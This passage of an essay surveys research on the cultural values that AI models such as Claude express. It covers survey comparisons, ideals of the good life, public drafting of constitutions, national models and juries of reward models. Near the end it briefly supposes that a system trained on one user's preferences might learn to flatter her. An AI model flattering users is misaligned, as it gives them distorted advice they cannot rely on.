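The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics, so researchers have used it to find out whose values a model's answers resemble. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) reviews several earlier studies. Atari and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao and colleagues found the same in 2024 when they compared five versions of GPT with people in 112 countries on ten questions. Within the United States, Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions disproportionately matched those of liberal, college-educated people.

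Pourdavood then put 55 survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4, five times each. He chose mostly questions on which countries disagree sharply. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the average answers in Germany (0.86) and the Netherlands (0.85), and least with those in Libya (0.28). The United States ranked fourteenth, at 0.77. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, Claude's position lay outside the range of all 90 countries.

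| Question | Claude | Lowest country average | Highest country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 10 | 1.12 | 9.02 |
| Is the death penalty justifiable? (same scale) | 1 | 1.67 | 7.18 |
| Is it justifiable for parents to beat children? (same scale) | 1 | 1.23 | 6.01 |
| Do men make better leaders? (4 is the strongest disagreement) | 4 | 1.73 | 3.69 |

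Pourdavood concludes that Claude takes positions "no human population holds". This is less strange than it sounds, because it compares one respondent with national averages. A country can average 10 only if everyone in it answers 10. Many Dutch students think homosexuality is always justifiable, which is an answer of 10, so they also fall outside the range of averages for all 90 countries.

More strikingly, Claude gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions. Everyone who consults the same model gets much the same opinion, whereas people in the same country can give answers as different as 3 and 9.

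Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay, and added a sentence placing the user in one of twelve countries. This made almost no difference to the advice, which shifted by an average of 0.11 standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally considered small) and didn't change at all in three cases out of four. When it did change, it moved towards the country's values 60% of the time. Claude presented several views but leaned towards one in 61% of replies, and gave a clear recommendation in 30%. It left the matter to the user's culture or values in only 3.5%.

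Another copy of Claude scored this advice, although a human who checked 40 of the replies agreed closely with its scores. A single sentence naming a country is also a weak hint. Anthropic's finding that Claude's tone varies by language doesn't contradict the result, since a reply can be warmer without giving different advice. Claude Sonnet 4 came out before the 2026 constitution, so the study concerns the earlier principles.

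Pourdavood suggests that the wording of those principles pushed the model to extremes. The model had to choose the response that was *least* discriminatory or *most* supportive of freedom, and applying a superlative to every question favours the most extreme answer each time. He can't separate this effect from that of the training data. If he is right, a rule to choose the response that most supports a person's growth would favour urging Ana to grow every time, while a rule to help her grow if she wants to would not.

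These results show that a model can acquire the outlook of some groups rather than others, and then give it to nearly everyone. They don't show that models favour ambition, since most of the 55 questions were about tolerance, religion, gender, morality and politics.

### What kind of life people say they want

Evidence about ideal lives is closer to Ana's situation. The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of good life. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful* describes a happy life as one of comfort, joy and security, a meaningful life as one of purpose and coherence, and a psychologically rich life as one of variety, novelty and experiences that change a person's perspective.

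Oishi's team asked people in nine countries whether they would choose a happy, meaningful or psychologically rich life if they could have only one. Scientific American reported that between 49.7% and 69.9% chose the happy life, depending on the country, and between 14.2% and 38.5% chose the meaningful one. The rich life came last, with shares ranging from 6.7% in Singapore to 16.8% in Germany, according to mindbodygreen, which put the total sample at 3,728 people. However, when people described their ideal lives using a list of features, they picked some from all three.

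Ana's life is mostly of the first kind. If a developer's staff saw novelty and constant learning as the obvious marks of a good life, the developer would be promoting the option that the fewest people chose. The Psychologist adds that people with psychologically richer lives were more politically liberal and more supportive of social change. If the same is true of raters, a model could be trained towards both their politics and their taste for variety, although none of these studies tested that.

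Responding by training every assistant to promote the happy life would be a mistake, because a 60% majority would override the others, as the 70% did in the reward example. People's choices also look different in retrospect. When the researchers asked 1,611 American adults how their lives would have gone without their biggest regret, about 28% said their lives would have been psychologically richer.

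Maximising happiness is itself a local ideal. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) reanalysed two large studies of the level of satisfaction that people in 61 countries consider ideal. They concluded that societies whose members aim for the highest possible level tend to be WEIRD (Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic). They quote a Japanese adult who, when asked whether he was happy, replied that he had "never thought about such a thing" in his whole life.

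*Happiness around the world* describes the Interdependent Happiness Scale, a measure developed by researchers in Japan that fits this outlook better. It measures harmony with other people, the absence of upsets, and being ordinary in the sense of doing about as well as everyone else. Ana would probably score well on it, and might score worse if she became a manager. People outside East Asia also associate happiness with harmony. For *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, researchers asked people to define happiness in their own words, and harmony was the most common psychological definition in every country studied except Croatia.

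Ana might think a satisfaction score of 8 is enough. An assistant that tried to raise it to 10 could then be imposing an ideal on her, even though it looked only at how she felt.

### Ideals on the other side

An assistant that only supports Ana's decision also applies an ideal, which is that a career is the business of the person who has it. If her family lived on pooled earnings, her parents might think the promotion was partly theirs to decide. Raz himself tied the value of autonomy to modern societies, and Nussbaum objected that many religious citizens reject it. If an ideal's social origin were enough to disqualify it, neutrality would be disqualified as well as ambition.

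But an ideal that comes from a small group in one part of the world can still be right, as the campaign against slavery was. It is more useful to ask what an ideal requires of people who don't share it than where it came from. An assistant that is neutral by default can still argue for the promotion if Ana wants to hear the case, and can help an ambitious colleague plan a career, whereas one that favours ambition by default tries to persuade Ana without being asked. Her parents still lose something under the neutral default, since they would like an assistant that took their side, but they lose less than Ana would under the other default because they can talk to her themselves.

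Ideals of growth have rivals that also have long histories. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, presents an ideal that values human limits. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII argued that workers should get rest in proportion to how much their work wears them down. Under such an ideal, stopping at a limit can be part of living well, so Ana's refusal needn't be a failure to develop.

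A developer who replaced self-help books with papal encyclicals in the training data might therefore produce a model that was kinder to Ana, but it would still promote one tradition's view of the good life. A user who wanted to find out how far she could push herself would object to it for the same reason Ana objects to the model that promotes ambition.

Letting the majority decide also has dangers, because some of the national averages in Pourdavood's data are intolerant. In at least one country, the average answer on whether beating children is justifiable is above the middle of the scale, and in another, people hardly ever think homosexuality is justifiable. A model that matched local opinion there would tell the father of a gay son that homosexuality isn't justifiable. Pourdavood says explicitly that he isn't asking for this.

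Developers also shouldn't treat all expert influence as the taste of an elite. If 70% of raters believed that a dose of medicine was safe and pharmacists knew that it wasn't, the assistant should follow the pharmacists. In Carl's case, someone who treats compulsive habits may know which ways of cutting down tend to work and how watching videos until two in the morning affects sleep. An assistant that ignored this knowledge out of respect for Carl's preferences would advise him poorly.

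The same expert has no special knowledge of how much an evening's amusement is worth to Carl. Mill's competent judges ran into trouble because they claimed that kind of knowledge. A developer reviewing a rubric could separate factual claims from judgments of worth by asking what evidence would prove each item wrong. That question is easy to answer for "Mentions that screens late at night can disturb sleep". For "Encourages the user towards more fulfilling activities", someone must first define "fulfilling", and Carl and the expert may disagree about the definition.

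### Letting the public draft the rules

One remedy is to let more people write the specification. *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024) describes an October 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution. About half of its concepts and values matched those in Anthropic's own version. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and wrote more about what a model should do than about what it should avoid.

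Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, particularly disability and physical appearance. This is encouraging for contented disabled people, whose testimony outsiders tend to dismiss. But all the participants lived in one country, and a test for social bias wouldn't detect a model that treated quiet evenings as wasted time.

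OpenAI's 2025 survey was more international, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. A third of the participants were in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the ranking. OpenAI's AI judge ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

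The 80% figure shows broad agreement with one judge's reading of the Model Spec, on prompts and responses that OpenAI had selected. Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It also focused on preferences that the participants shared, so if only a minority cared about being left alone, their view probably wouldn't have led to a proposal.

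*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests how national AI models could protect minorities, using Denmark as its example. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would include the minority's wording alongside the majority's, with equal standing. Suppose the main text said that the model should encourage people to develop their abilities. The minority text might say that it should do so only when they ask. Developers could then have the model present both views, or make the minority's version available as a setting.

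A disagreement counts as contested only if it is about values, continues after informed discussion and belongs to a group rather than to individuals. Contented people's disagreements may not meet the last condition. Ana likes having her evenings free, but she doesn't belong to a group that represents this preference, and she is unlikely to give up her evenings for drafting meetings. People who volunteer to write constitutions probably have more public ambition than most people.

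When Beltoft and colleagues simulated their process, the constitution remained stable even with half the citizens acting in bad faith, as long as people with good intentions held 75% of the seats on the deliberative body. This is some evidence that such a process could resist sabotage. It doesn't show that real participants would consider the people who didn't take part. A random sample of citizens, paid for their time, would probably be more likely to do so than volunteers.

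### Models for particular communities

If one constitution can't suit everyone, developers could train a separate model for each country or community. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a serious drawback to this approach. They trained six openly available models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then asked each model to play particular people, such as a female teacher in China, and compared its answers with those of real respondents.

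After training, the models matched the real answers better, by about 2 to 12 points out of 100, but they gave nearly the same answers whoever they were playing. Zhang and colleagues measured how much answers differed between people from different countries. Real people scored 37.9, the untrained models 17.5 to 31.2, and the trained models less than 11. Real people used an average of 3.6 options per question, while the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7.

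Much of this is the 70% problem again, although these models learned by imitating answers rather than earning rewards. A model that has to give one answer will be right most often if it gives the most popular one. On questions with a scale, it can also do well by choosing something near the middle. More than half of the real respondents said that they trusted people of other nationalities "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. That option was close to most people's answers even though it wasn't the most common. If a model learned in the same way how hard to push people about their careers, it might push everybody a little, which could suit neither Ana nor her ambitious colleague.

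The match got worse for some people. For one Nigerian persona, it declined in every family of models, falling from 51.5 to 37.6 in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models, with at most nine billion parameters, and one kind of training, so larger models or other methods may flatten differences less. But a Nigerian or Danish model won't necessarily represent the variety of Nigerians or Danes, and a contented person in an ambitious country could be worse off with a national model than with a global one.

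### Juries of reward models

Freedman proposes keeping people's disagreements in the system instead of averaging them. A developer first learns a small set of scoring functions that together capture how people's preferences vary. Each person's reward model is a weighted mix of those functions, and earlier research suggests that as few as ten comparisons are enough to estimate someone's weights. When a user asks a question, the language model generates several candidate replies, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer can add new jurors without retraining everything else.

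Freedman tested the method with simulated people whose values she based on the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially. In an invented example of the voting rule's effect, 100 jurors rank three replies to Ana's request: a plain note, a note with the hopeful ending, and a message urging her to accept the post.

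| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Urge her to accept | Hopeful note | Plain note |
| 40 | Plain note | Hopeful note | Urge her to accept |
| 15 | Hopeful note | Plain note | Urge her to accept |

If the reply with the most first choices wins, the assistant urges her to accept, since that reply has 45 votes. Under instant runoff, the hopeful note drops out first and its 15 votes go to the plain note, which wins by 55 to 45. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, and the hopeful note wins with 115 points, against 95 for the plain note and 90 for urging her to accept.

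Freedman cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that ordinary training from pooled human feedback implicitly uses the Borda count, so developers can adopt this voting rule without ever having thought about voting. In this example, the Borda count is the rule that puts the hopeful sentence into Ana's note. Freedman prefers instant runoff for her own system because language models tend to produce clusters of similar replies, and adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't change the result under instant runoff.

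A jury makes the choice of rule explicit, so people can inspect it and argue about it. But somebody still has to pick the jurors and decide how to generate the candidates, and if none of the candidates is a plain note, the jury can't choose one. A majority of jurors could also outvote Ana on a matter that concerns only her. For a decision like hers, it would be better to use her own reward model as the only juror, although the system might then learn to flatter her.

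### User settings and several centres of oversight

Letting users adjust the assistant avoids the vote. Some evidence suggests that explicit instructions work better than hints. In Tao and colleagues' study, telling a GPT model to answer as a person from a given country brought its answers closer to that country's for 71% to 81% of countries, though large gaps remained, especially in the Global South. Pourdavood got almost no change from merely mentioning a country. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions, but it suggests that Ana should write "I like my job as it is, so please don't suggest promotions" rather than expect the assistant to infer this from what it knows about her.

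Ana can't use settings to correct a slight lean she has never noticed. OpenAI accepts that a model's defaults are powerful no matter how much people can personalise it, and says that future work might define several defaults that reflect different value systems. Someone would still have to decide which of these defaults a new user starts with.

*Positive Alignment* recommends that many institutions adapt and oversee models, but this protects Ana only if those institutions are really independent. If five organisations build on the same base model, buy ratings from the same contractor and use the same AI judge, their models could still produce the same hopeful sentence, even if each organisation publishes a different constitution.

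Outside bodies could check for this without agreeing on what a good life is. A consumer group, a trade union and a church could each run the thousand-note test on every company's model, in several languages, and publish the results. The church might want more encouragement and the union less, but both could use the same count.
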